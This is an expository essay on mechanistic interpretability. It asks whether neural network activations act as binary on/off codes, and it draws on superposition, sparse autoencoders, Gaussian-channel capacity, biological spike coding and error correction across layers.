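# Binary Codes in Neural Network Activations: Why They Might Form and How to Test Whether They Are Used

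## What it means for a continuous activation to carry a discrete code

An artificial neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers and outputs one number, its activation, which the next layer takes as input. Activations vary continuously: a neuron can output 0.02, 1.7 or 1.71. But later layers may respond only to whether the number is near zero or large. The neuron then works as a switch, and the difference between 1.7 and 1.71 has no effect on later layers. Whether trained networks work this way is a question for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a network's behaviour, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A description of a network as a set of switches would be much shorter than one in real numbers, but it would be wrong if such small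 differences in activation affected what the network does.

The artificial neurons of the 1940s were binary threshold units, which output one of two values (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*). Designers later replaced the step with continuous functions because backpropagation, the standard training method, uses gradients to adjust weights, and a step function provides no useful gradient. The question now is whether training makes units that were designed to be continuous behave like binary ones.

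### Neurons and the region near zero

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results with a constant, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It then passes z through an activation function φ and outputs h = φ(z). Two activation functions matter most here:

- ReLU(z) = z if z is positive, and 0 otherwise.
- GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z.

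ReLU turns every negative sum into exactly 0, so "off" has a precise meaning. Positive sums pass through unchanged, so a sum of 0.01 comes out as 0.01. If there is a gap between near-zero and large values where activations rarely fall, it must come from the weights and the inputs.

GELU behaves almost like ReLU far from zero, where a sum of 3 gives 2.996 and a sum of −3 gives −0.004. Between these, as the sum increases, the output falls to a minimum of about −0.17 and then rises, so sums of −1.5 and −0.25 both give about −0.10. A GELU neuron that is "off" therefore still outputs small negative numbers that vary with the input.

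Defining an on/off pattern requires a threshold. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, count a ReLU neuron as on when its activation is above zero. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend this to smoother functions in *The Sign Code*. ReLU and GELU both preserve the sign of the pre-activation z, so each activation splits exactly into a sign and a magnitude, h = S · M, where S is +1 or −1 (zero counts as −1) and M is the absolute value of h. The sign code is the list of these signs. Zero is a convenient threshold but not obviously the right one for GELU, since it separates 0.01 from −0.01 even though the next layer receives nearly the same number.

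### Transformers, features and superposition

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each block of the network adds to it twice. First an attention layer adds information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, adds values computed from the token's own vector. The neurons described above are in the MLP, which typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

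An activation function acts on each MLP neuron separately, so it is natural to describe single neurons as on or off. The coordinates of the residual stream have no similar special status. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged but would change which coordinates are near zero. An on/off pattern over raw residual coordinates is therefore arbitrary, and one has to find meaningful directions first.

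Those directions usually represent features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction and an activation vector as a sum of directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. A network can hold more features than it has neurons by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference between features. If two directions of unit length overlap by 0.1 and one feature is active at strength 1, a readout of the other gives 0.1 where it should give 0. A bias of −0.1 followed by a ReLU removes the false signal, but it also reduces every true signal by 0.1. Interference is rare when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. In the paper's artificial data, each feature is exactly 0 most of the time and otherwise takes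 a random value between 0 and 1. Each value therefore gives both whether the feature is present and to what degree, and the training objective rewards the network for recovering the degree.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo superposition. It approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ x₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

where the dᵢ are learned directions, M is much larger than the dimension of x, and only a few of the coefficients fᵢ are above zero on any input. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) observe in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the encoder does two jobs: it detects which features are active, and it estimates how large they are. The usual penalty for sparsity helps with detection but drags the estimates downwards, so they gave each job its own path.

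Some of the on/off structure in such features comes from the autoencoder used to extract them. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, so exactly k features are on whether or not the network itself uses a fixed number. A gated autoencoder in effect applies a function that outputs zero up to a threshold and then jumps, so the design itself can create a gap between zero and the smallest nonzero coefficients. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, also warn against inferring that information is absent because its feature is off, since a more specialised feature sometimes absorbs the information that a general one would have carried.

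### Binary, graded and mixed codes

Let h be the vector of activations in one layer for one input. Let g be the rest of the computation, from h to the output, with everything that bypasses the layer held fixed. Choose thresholds, and write s(h) for the resulting on/off pattern, a string of ones and zeros. The network uses the layer as a **binary code** if

g(h) = g(h′) whenever s(h) = s(h′)

for all naturally occurring h and h′, that is, all activation vectors that real inputs produce. Someone who knew only s(h) could then work out the output.

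This definition is strict, and it deliberately requires that the code be used. Neuroscientists often use the term more loosely. The 2012 paper *Encoding binary neural codes in networks of threshold-linear neurons* defines a binary neural code as any collection of on/off patterns over a set of neurons, with no condition on what happens downstream. By that definition, every layer has a binary code once someone picks a threshold.

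Real networks will not satisfy the equation exactly, since almost any change to an activation shifts the output slightly. In practice, experimenters require only the same top prediction, or output probabilities that agree within a stated tolerance. A more serious problem is that the condition can hold trivially. In a layer with thousands of neurons, perhaps no two inputs in the dataset share a whole pattern, so no pair could violate it. Experimenters avoid this by replacing values one unit at a time, for example by giving an active neuron the value it took on another input where it was also active. However, this can create combinations of values that no input would produce.

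In a **graded code**, the output depends on the exact size of the activations. If the code is purely graded, moving an activation from just below the threshold to just above it changes the output no more than an equally small step anywhere else.

A **mixed code** lies between the two. Write m for the magnitudes and the output as F_s(m), so that the pattern s selects a function and the magnitudes are its argument. Göring and colleagues note that once the on/off pattern of every neuron in a ReLU network is fixed, the network is an affine map (a weighted sum plus a constant). Every ReLU network therefore has this form, so the form alone shows very little. The mixed hypothesis is informative only if changing the pattern changes what the network computes (say, which word it predicts), while changing magnitudes within a pattern changes only how much (say, how confident the prediction is). An investigator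 has to define in advance which changes in the output count as changes in what the network computes.

Even then, the continuous part of an activation may specify what is present as well as how strongly. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) decompose the activations of vision models into small groups of directions, then determine separately which groups are present and where the activation lies within each. In the image classifier InceptionV1, they found one group that is active for curves of every orientation, and the values within that group give the curve's angle.

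Mixed and graded codes both violate the equation for a binary code, so a network that fails the binary test could have either.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Concluding that a layer is binary because its activations form two clumps requires three separate claims. *Separation* means that the values fall into two groups with a gap between them. *Information* means that knowing which group each value falls in helps predict some property of the input. *Exclusive use* means that later computation depends only on the grouping, which is the definition of a binary code.

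Two neurons, A and B, are enough to show how these differ. The network processes photographs that each show one cat or one dog. On every photograph, one neuron outputs 0 and the other outputs a value between 2 and 4. Separation is perfect, since any threshold between 0 and 2 divides the zero outputs from the others.

Now let the choice of active neuron depend on something irrelevant: A is on if the brightness of a certain corner pixel is an odd number, and B is on if it is even. Let the active value run from 2 to 3 for cats and from 3 to 4 for dogs. The on/off pattern then contains no information about the animal, while A + B identifies it every time, according to whether the sum exceeds 3. The values are as neatly separated as anyone could wish, and all the information about the animal is in the magnitudes. (The pattern is perfectly informative about the pixel. Information is always about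 something, and a claim of this kind has to name the property.)

Next, rewire the neurons so that A is on for dogs and B for cats, with an active value that grows from 2 to 4 with the size of the animal in the frame. The pattern now gives the species without error. What code is this? It depends on the next layer:

| Next layer computes | A = 2, B = 0 (small dog) | A = 4, B = 0 (large dog) | A = 0, B = 4 (large cat) | Code |
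|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 2 | 4 | 4 | graded |
| A − B | 2 | 4 | −4 | mixed |
| 1 if A > 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | binary |

The activations are the same in every row, so neither a histogram of them nor a probe (a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations) could distinguish the three cases. With A + B, the species is fully present in the pattern but has no effect on the output. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, a 2026 paper, states the general result as a proposition that a property can be recoverable from a representation even though setting that property to any value leaves the classifier's output unchanged.

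This also happens outside small examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which an object's category could be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised it. The paper recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. More powerful probes may make the problem worse. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports the concern that a complex probe may pick up features the network itself never uses.

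The lack of a gap in an activation's histogram also doesn't rule out a binary code. Suppose A takes every value from 0 to 4 equally often, and the next layer still outputs 1 if A > 1 and 0 otherwise. The histogram is flat, but the network uses only whether A is above 1.

### How much each part could hold

One reason to suspect that the pattern of active features carries most of the information is that, when few features are active, the pattern can hold more information than their magnitudes can. For example, a sparse autoencoder might have 32,768 features, of which 64 are active on a given token. These are ordinary settings. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses 64 active features and eight times as many features as the model has dimensions, which would be 32,768 for a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also keeps 64 active,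 on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

Naming one feature out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, since 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Naming 64 of them takes 960 bits. But a list of names also has an order, which means nothing here, and 64 items have about 2²⁹⁶ possible orders. Subtracting gives

log₂ C(32,768, 64) ≈ 960 − 296 = 664 bits,

where C(32,768, 64) is the number of ways to choose 64 features. If each active feature also has a magnitude that can take 16 distinguishable levels, that adds 4 bits per feature, or 64 × 4 = 256 bits. The choice of features has room for about 72% of the total. For the magnitudes to catch up, each would need more than 10 bits, or roughly 1,300 levels.

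Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) do a similar calculation in *Interpretability as Compression*. For an autoencoder on the language model GPT-2 with 65 of 25,000 features active and 7 bits per magnitude, they put the upper bound at 1,405 bits per token. About 950 of those bits identify the active features. Ignoring the order of the features would reduce that to about 648 bits, which is still more than the 455 used for the magnitudes.

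The on/off pattern's advantage over the magnitudes depends on sparsity. In a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons with half of them on, the pattern can hold at most 1,000 bits, while the 500 nonzero magnitudes can hold 2,000 at 4 bits each.

All of these figures are calculated upper bounds. The 664 bits assume that every set of 64 features is equally likely, but features are far from independent. For example, a feature for French text and one for French articles will tend to be active together. The actual information is the entropy of the distribution of patterns, which could be far lower. If only 1,024 sets appeared, the pattern would hold at most 10 bits. Even if an activation can carry information, the network may not use it, as the species in the A + B network shows. The 4 bits per magnitude are also an assumption, because the number of levels that later layers can distinguish depends on the noise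 in each activation.

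## Why noise favours a few well-separated values

Most trained networks contain no randomness when they run, so the noise in an activation is mainly interference from other features. Rounding in the arithmetic and any randomness that designers add during training also contribute. The simplest way to study the effects of noise is to treat one activation as a communication channel. An earlier layer sends a value x, and the next layer receives y = x + n and has to recover x from y. The noise n is drawn at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

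### The error in reading one activation

Suppose x is either 0 or A, equally often. The best rule is to guess A whenever y is above the midpoint, A/2. If x is 0, the guess is wrong when the noise exceeds A/2. If x is A, it is wrong when the noise falls below −A/2. Both have the same probability, so

P(error) = Q(A/2s),

where Q(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution exceeds t. For A = 6s this is Q(3) ≈ 0.00135, or about one error in 740 readings.

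Eight equally spaced levels in the same range are 6s/7 ≈ 0.86s apart, so noise of just over 0.43s is enough to carry a value past the midpoint between two levels. The six inner levels can be misread in either direction and the two outer ones in only one, so the next layer misreads, on average, a fraction 2 × (7/8) × Q(0.43) ≈ 0.58 of the values.

But most of these errors land on a neighbouring level, so the reading still narrows down what the earlier layer sent. Mutual information measures this as the average number of bits that a reading provides about x. For equally likely levels, with each reading rounded to the nearest level, the figures are:

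| Levels between 0 and 6s | Wrong readings | Bits per reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 8.9% | 1.12 |
| 4 | 24% | 1.06 |
| 8 | 58% | 1.05 |

By this measure eight levels are slightly better than two, and three are better than either. How much errors matter relative to bits depends on what the levels stand for. Reading a 5 as a 4 does little harm if the levels are amounts of something, such as brightness, but it is as bad as any other mistake if they are labels for eight unrelated words. The argument for two levels is therefore much stronger for labels than for amounts.

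Even an error of 0.13% may be too high, partly because errors can build up over many layers, and partly because a layer may have to read many features at once. Take the earlier example of 32,768 features with 64 active. With A = 6s and the threshold at the midpoint, noise would switch on about 44 absent features for every token, nearly as many as the real ones. Since absent features are so much more common, the threshold should be higher. If a share p of the features is active, the threshold that minimises the total number of errors is

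A/2 + (s²/A) · ln((1 − p)/p),

which here is 4.04s instead of 3s. The expected number of false features then drops to about one per token, at the cost of missing one or two real ones.

We can estimate s in a language model from the interference between features. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. If 64 features are active at strength 1, their combined interference with the reading of another feature has a standard deviation of about √64 × 1/64 = 0.125, so a feature at strength 1 is eight standard deviations above zero. This estimate is rough because the directions a network learns aren't random.

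### Smith's theorem: finitely many values, but not always two

Unequally spaced levels, or a signal that varies continuously, might carry more information than equally spaced levels. Smith (1971) showed that when a signal is confined to a fixed range and read through Gaussian noise, the distribution of x that maximises the mutual information is unique, symmetric about the middle of the range, and uses only finitely many values. Dytso, Yagli and colleagues (2019), who review the history in *The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel*, call the discreteness perhaps surprising. Nothing in the set-up requires a discrete signal, since the channel accepts any value in the range and the receiver sees y without rounding.

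The proof is by contradiction. For each x, let i(x) measure how much the distribution of y when the sender transmits x differs from the overall distribution of y. At the optimum, i(x) equals the channel's capacity C (the largest achievable mutual information) at every value in use and is at most C at every other allowed value. Otherwise the sender could increase the mutual information by shifting probability to values with higher i(x). Suppose the optimum used infinitely many values. Because the allowed range is bounded, these values would have to cluster around some point. Gaussian noise makes i(x) so smooth that if it equals C at infinitely many clustered points, it must equal C for every real number x. Then y would have to be equally likely everywhere from minus infinity to infinity, which no probability distribution allows.

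In the theorem, the optimal number of values depends on the full width of the range, R, and is not always two. *An Improved Lower Bound on Cardinality of Support* (Wang, Barletta and Dytso, 2025) cites earlier work showing that two values, one at each end, are optimal only while R is at most about 3.33s. Beyond that, a third value appears in the middle, and three values remain optimal up to about 5.57s. A range of 6s is past that point. At R = 3.33s, a two-level reading is wrong 4.8% of the time, so two values are the most informative choice only when the noise causes at least about that many errors.

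As the noise weakens, the optimal number of values grows, and the values also become harder to tell apart. Wang and colleagues prove that their number grows faster than R/s, which disproves an earlier conjecture by Dytso and colleagues that the two grow in proportion. The average spacing between values therefore shrinks relative to the noise. In a very wide range the optimal x is still discrete, but its values are so close together that the noise blurs them, and y looks almost uniform. A gap between near-zero and large activations is therefore something to expect under strong noise. (The exact growth rate remains unknown, and the new bound improves on the old one only when R/s exceeds about 600,000.)

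Comparing two levels with a continuous signal spread evenly over the same range, with y left unrounded in both cases, makes this concrete:

- At R = 3.33s, two levels carry 0.82 bits and the continuous signal less than 0.48.
- At R = 6s they are almost level, with 0.99 bits against 0.97.
- At R = 20s, two levels still carry at most 1 bit and the continuous signal carries 2.4.

Wang and colleagues also give an upper limit of log₂(1 + R/4.13s) bits for any code. Carrying 4 bits in one magnitude, as the earlier comparison of patterns and magnitudes assumed, would take a range of at least 62 standard deviations. With the interference estimated above, where R = 8s, the limit is about 1.55 bits. This limit applies to a layer that reads each feature separately. A layer could exceed it by identifying which other features were active and subtracting their interference.

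Smith's theorem describes the best possible code for one activation with a hard limit on its size. Networks are trained to perform a task rather than to find this code, and ReLU has no upper limit, so the theorem is useful for deciding what to look for in a network but not for predicting what will be there.

### Short messages between biological neurons

Neuroscientists have studied a similar problem for decades. Biological neurons send spikes, and a receiving neuron has only a short time to count them. Bethge, Rotermund and Pawelzik, in *Binary Tuning is Optimal for Neural Rate Coding with High Temporal Resolution*, assumed that spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Their model neuron transmitted a number x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, by adjusting its average firing rate between zero and a maximum. They looked for the relationship between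 x and firing rate that let the receiver reconstruct x with the smallest average squared error.

The best code depended on the maximum average number of spikes in the counting window. Below about 2.98, the best neuron stayed silent for x below a threshold and fired at its maximum rate above it. Above 2.98, the best neuron also used intermediate rates, and for very long windows its rate rose smoothly in proportion to x². For a neuron that fires at most 100 times a second, the change comes at a window of about 30 milliseconds. A neuron that fires an average of three spikes per window still stays silent in e⁻³ ≈ 5% of windows, so here too binary coding is optimal only when the noise is considerable. The result is more striking because squared error ought to favour graded codes, since it penalises small errors only lightly. Maximising mutual information instead kept binary coding optimal up to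 about 3.5 spikes.

Bethge and colleagues found the optimum by searching only within chosen families of functions, so they didn't rule out a better function outside those families. *Second order phase transition in neural rate coding* proves that the switch from binary to graded coding exists for one of these families.

The best-known experimental case comes from the auditory cortex. DeWeese and Zador (2002, *Binary Coding in Auditory Cortex*) recorded 175 neurons in 16 anaesthetised rats while playing 32 different tones, each lasting 25 milliseconds. They used a method that isolates a single cell, because an ordinary electrode often picks up several neurons at once, which makes the responses look erratic. Many neurons fired either once or not at all. One neuron fired exactly one spike on all 25 repetitions of a tone, which a Poisson neuron with the same average would do about once in 10¹¹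 attempts. Most combinations of neuron and tone gave too few spikes for a statistical test, but of the 467 that gave enough, 242 varied significantly less than a Poisson process would. A fuller account, *Binary spiking in auditory cortex* (DeWeese, Wehr and Zador, 2003), also reports that most responses to tones were binary.

Limiting each neuron to one spike makes a group of neurons more reliable. If each neuron fires with probability p, the variance of its spike count is p(1 − p), while a Poisson neuron with the same average has variance p. A receiver that adds up spikes would therefore need 1/(1 − p) times as many Poisson neurons to get the same signal-to-noise ratio, or ten times as many when p = 0.9.

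But the rat neurons don't form a binary code in the sense that matters for artificial networks. A neuron's probability of firing varied smoothly with the frequency of the tone, so the number of neurons that fire can serve as a graded signal even though each neuron contributes 0 or 1. Tones of 100 milliseconds gave equally binary responses, but DeWeese and Zador suspected that the kind of sound mattered, and that sounds more like the moving edges used in vision experiments might produce graded responses. Bethge and colleagues acknowledge that most experiments find smooth responses. They also mention H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly, whose responses become more binary when the visual input is less noisy, which is the opposite of what one would expect if noise were the only reason for binary responses.

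### Adding noise while a network trains

In artificial networks, researchers can add noise and see what changes. Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2007), in *Semantic Hashing*, wanted short binary codes for searching large collections of documents. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on counts of the 2,000 most common words. The compressed code consisted of 128 logistic units, each of which computes

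σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

which is close to 0 for very negative z and close to 1 for very positive z. During the last stage of training they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each z.

For a unit with z = 0, noise of one standard deviation in either direction moves the output to 0.02 or 0.98, so the output carries almost no information to the rest of the network. For a unit with z = 12, the same noise leaves the output above 0.999. Training can therefore preserve information by making z very negative for some documents and very positive for others. In histograms of the 128 units, activations moved towards 0 and 1. Adding noise also worked better than penalising intermediate values directly.

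In *Discovering Binary Codes for Documents by Learning Deep Generative Models*, Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2011) trained an autoencoder, then set every code activation above 0.1 to 1 and the rest to 0. The resulting 128 bits found related documents more accurately than 128 real numbers from latent semantic analysis, an older linear method, though they call the improvement slight. Because the two sets of codes come from different models, the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the autoencoder lost through thresholding. Converting the latent semantic analysis values to bits made the results significantly worse, so binarisation can evidently reduce accuracy when training hasn't prepared a code for it.

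*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) found the same split in the messages that networks send each other. Its agents cooperated on tasks such as a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time and can communicate only through a light switch. During training, each message was a real number, to which the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 2 before applying a logistic function. After training, the system replaced every positive message with 1 and every other message with 0. Agents trained without noise learned messages clustered around a central value, while those trained with noise learned messages in two separate groups.

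According to Foerster and colleagues, only two values are reliably distinguishable once the standard deviation of the noise exceeds 2. The explanation is similar to the error calculation above. At a standard deviation of 2, values six standard deviations apart differ by 12, but the logistic function is nearly flat outside a range about 10 units wide. Foerster and colleagues also found that much less noise is enough to make messages discrete when extra bits bring no extra reward. The number of values agents settle on therefore depends on the task as well as the noise.

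Both experiments used logistic units, which are flat at both ends. ReLU is flat only below zero, so noise has no effect on the output when z is far below zero but passes through fully when z is far above it. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) worked out how this affects training. Near the threshold, noise also shifts the average output, because ReLU cuts off fluctuations below zero. If the noise in z has standard deviation s, the shift is 0.4s at z = 0 but only 0.0004s when z is 3s above or below zero. Training should therefore keep neurons off most of the time and push z well above zero when they are on.

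They tested this on a network with one layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons, which had to reconstruct small photographs from noisy copies. More noise led to fewer active neurons per image. Most values of z fell below zero and the rest formed a long tail above it, so they didn't form two clean groups. Bricken and colleagues say the tail would ideally be a separate hump, but that this depends on the features in the data. This gives a clear "off" state and a graded "on" state, which would suit a mixed code at least as well as a binary one.

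They found similar sparsity in small language models with the GPT-2 design. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 3 before each MLP reduced the share of active neurons from 17% to 6% in the first layer, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third. Activations stayed sparse after the researchers removed the noise, with no significant loss of performance. Logistic units didn't become sparse in their other experiments. Their theory predicts that noise will push such units to either extreme, as it did in the document codes and the agents' messages.

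If the range of activations is unlimited, a network can also reduce the effect of noise by making its activations larger. When Bricken and colleagues added noise deeper inside a three-layer network, the weights before that point grew very large, and so did the activations. If the noise stays fixed while activations grow tenfold, a range of 6s becomes 60s. Eight levels then have an error rate of about 2 in 100,000, so there is little reason to use fewer. Larger activations don't help against interference, which grows along with the activations that cause it. Experiments that add noise of a fixed size may therefore underestimate how strongly interference pushes a network to use fewer levels.

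### Redundancy as an alternative

A network can also repeat a value across several neurons instead of spacing its values further apart. If k neurons carry the same value with independent noise, their average has noise of s/√k. To fit eight levels within 6s and keep three standard deviations between each level and the nearest midpoint, as before, the noise must fall to s/7, which requires 49 neurons. Three binary neurons can also represent eight values (2³ = 8), and at A = 6s all three readings are correct 99.6% of the time.

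The three-neuron code needs far fewer neurons than the 49-neuron average, but it is harder to set up. The neuron for the last binary digit has to switch at every step as the underlying quantity rises through its eight levels, which a single threshold on that quantity can't achieve. Errors can also be larger, because misreading the first digit changes the answer by four levels, while the average of 49 neurons will almost never be off by more than one.

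Binary neurons with staggered thresholds avoid both problems. Each one switches on at a different point along the scale, and the receiver counts how many are on. With N neurons, the thresholds are about 1/N of the scale apart, so the squared error can shrink as 1/N². Bethge and colleagues found that the error can't shrink faster than 1/N for neurons whose responses rise smoothly over the whole scale. Staggered neurons don't have to be perfectly binary to gain this advantage, as long as each one changes from off to on over less than 1/N of the scale.

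Averaging needs spare neurons, but a network in superposition has more features than neurons. It also removes only noise that is independent across neurons. If two neurons are exact copies, they receive the same interference, so averaging them leaves it unchanged.

However, only redundancy protects against some kinds of noise, such as dropout, a training method that randomly sets a fraction D of a layer's neurons to zero. A wide gap between off and on doesn't help, because a neuron that dropout has set to zero looks the same as one that was already off. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculate that a layer with capacity C can still transmit about C(1 − D) if it spreads information redundantly over its neurons. They then trained image networks with different amounts of dropout and measured how the activations varied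 across inputs. With more dropout, the variation was concentrated in fewer directions, which is a sign of redundancy. The activations also followed the path of a moving dot more smoothly, so this form of noise made the layer as a whole more continuous. Individual neurons could still be binary, since many on/off neurons with staggered thresholds can also add up to a smooth response.

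## How rounding stops errors from building up across layers

A language model may have dozens of layers, and a value that an early layer computes may pass through most of them before it affects the output. If every layer adds some noise, the total grows with depth unless something removes it, so small errors can become harmful. Rounding each value to the nearest of a few levels removes most of the noise at every step, which is a second reason for a network to use well-separated values.

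### A value copied through 48 layers

Suppose a network copies a value from layer to layer 48 times. The value is either 0 or 10s, and each copy adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. If no layer rounds, the variances add, so the total noise has a standard deviation of √48 × s ≈ 6.9s. The last layer reads the value by comparing it with the midpoint, 5s, so it is wrong with probability Q(5/6.9) ≈ 23.5%.

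Now suppose each layer rounds its input, outputting 0 if the input is below 5s and 10s otherwise. The probability that noise causes a mistake is Q(5) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ in any one layer and about 1 in 70,000 over the 48 layers. Without rounding, the two levels would have to be about 58s apart to be that reliable.

Rounding has to happen often, because once noise has carried a value past the midpoint, rounding makes the mistake permanent:

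| Rounding | Wrong final readings |
|---|---|
| never | 23.5% |
| every fourth layer | 7% |
| every second layer | 0.5% |
| every layer | 0.0014% |

Rounding doesn't have to be exact to stop errors from building up. If each layer only halves the distance between a value and the nearest level, the accumulated noise settles at about 1.15s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise each layer adds, however deep the network is. But a layer that shrank every difference would also pull the two levels together, so it has to stretch differences somewhere between them. A network that corrects errors this way should therefore respond weakly to changes near its usual values and strongly to changes in the narrow zones between them, which experimenters can check.

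Rounding also works with more than two levels. Eight levels spaced 10s apart would preserve a value across the 48 layers about as well, if the network can use a range of 70s.

### Where the noise could come from

Apart from interference, the sources of noise mentioned earlier are small or temporary. Dropout acts only during training, and rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changes each number by at most 0.4%, compared with the 12.5% estimated earlier for interference with a feature at strength 1. Varied inputs can also act as noise, because the same feature may have different strengths in different sentences.

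Unlike the random noise in the example, interference is a fixed function of which other features are active, which can make it worse. Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of depth, but repeated pushes in the same direction add up in proportion to depth. A push of just over 0.1s per layer can carry a value past the midpoint after 48 layers, even with no other noise. Rounding at every layer would remove this error completely.

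Because interference is repeatable, a later layer can learn to subtract it. Training can also give the largest overlaps to features that rarely occur together. The residual stream carries values forward by addition, so they don't need to be recopied at every layer. The example fits best where each layer recomputes something from the previous layer's result.

### Error correction for features in superposition

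Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, analyzed a case where errors build up from layer to layer. A layer with d neurons holds m Boolean features (each 0 or 1), where m is larger than d and only a few features are active at once. The layer represents the features with interference ε if, for each feature, some weighted sum of the layer's activations is within ε of the feature's value.

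Their basic operation is AND, which is 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. One neuron can compute it as ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1), but using a separate neuron for every pair of m features would take about m²/2 neurons. In their construction, each neuron instead adds up a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. The average of all the neurons whose subsets contain both b₁ and b₂ is close to the AND of that pair, but slightly off because other active features sometimes fall in the same subsets.

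The next layer receives these slightly wrong values and can amplify their errors. If b₁ and b₂ should both be 1 but arrive as 1.1, then ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1) gives 1.2 instead of 1. The error has doubled, and ten such steps would multiply it by about a thousand. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each computing layer with a correction layer, which returns the same Boolean features with the interference divided by a large factor. Their lemma requires the incoming interference to be small already, around 1/√d, and the number of features m to be at most about d^1.5 (both up to logarithmic factors). A network of width d that alternates the two kinds of layer can run Boolean circuits about d^1.5 features wide. The depth of these circuits can be any polynomial in their width, and the network fails only on a negligible fraction of inputs.

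For a single feature, a simple way to correct errors uses two ReLU neurons:

f(z) = 2·ReLU(z − ¼) − 2·ReLU(z − ¾)

This function is 0 for every z below ¼ and 1 for every z above ¾, so 0.1 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1. But it requires two neurons per feature, and a network in superposition has fewer than one neuron per feature, so the correction layer has to share its neurons among features. It reduces the interference but doesn't eliminate it.

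The same function distorts a feature that can take any value between 0 and 1, turning 0.2 into 0 and 0.6 into 0.7. No other function of that one reading would remove the error, because a reading of 0.37 could be a true value of 0.37 or a true value of 0.35 with interference of 0.02. Hänni and colleagues leave features with more than two values to future work, so they haven't shown that a network can't handle them. A network might work out the error using information other than that reading.

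A layer can also limit its corrections to absent features. If 64 of 32,768 features are active, the other 32,704 should read exactly 0. Setting every small reading to 0 removes the interference from nearly all of these and leaves the active features' magnitudes unchanged, including any errors. Error correction, like the training noise described earlier, is therefore about as consistent with a mixed code as with a binary one.

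### What unreliable parts can compute

In the 48-layer example, the rounding never fails. In 1956, John von Neumann addressed the harder case where every part of a circuit sometimes fails, including the parts that correct errors. *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of his construction that computes each bit three times and takes a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with a small probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability about 3p². An error rate of 1% becomes 0.03%, and voting again on three such results reduces it to 0.00003%. The gates that count the votes are faulty too, but the method still works if each gate fails less often than some threshold. For one version built from NAND gates (which output 0 only when both inputs are 1), the threshold is about 2.4%.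 Below the threshold, the circuit can be made as reliable as its designer wants by adding a modest number of gates.

Voting works because correct copies of a bit are identical. Copies of a real number with Gaussian noise almost always differ, so the network has to average them, and Zlokapa and colleagues point out that reducing the error to ε then takes about 1/ε² neurons. They also found a way to protect real values against faults that resemble dropout, in which a ReLU neuron occasionally outputs 0 instead of the right number. The median of three copies usually recovers that number exactly, and the method works for failure rates up to about 3.7%.

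Gaussian-like noise limits what recurrent networks can compute. These networks feed their activations back in as input and may have to preserve a value for any number of steps. *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (Maass and Orponen, 1998) considers any system whose state is a point in a bounded region. The system reads a string one symbol at a time, and noise shifts its state after each step. Suppose that, for some fixed ρ > 0, the system has a probability of at least ½ + ρ of correctly deciding whether any given string belongs to a language. If the noise has a reasonably smooth distribution, then however weak it is, the language must be regular, which means that a machine with a finite number of states can recognise it.

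No finite-state machine can recognise every string made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, because it would have to count without limit. A noiseless network could store the count n as the activation 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, but noise of 0.001 would make counts of 10 and 11 indistinguishable.

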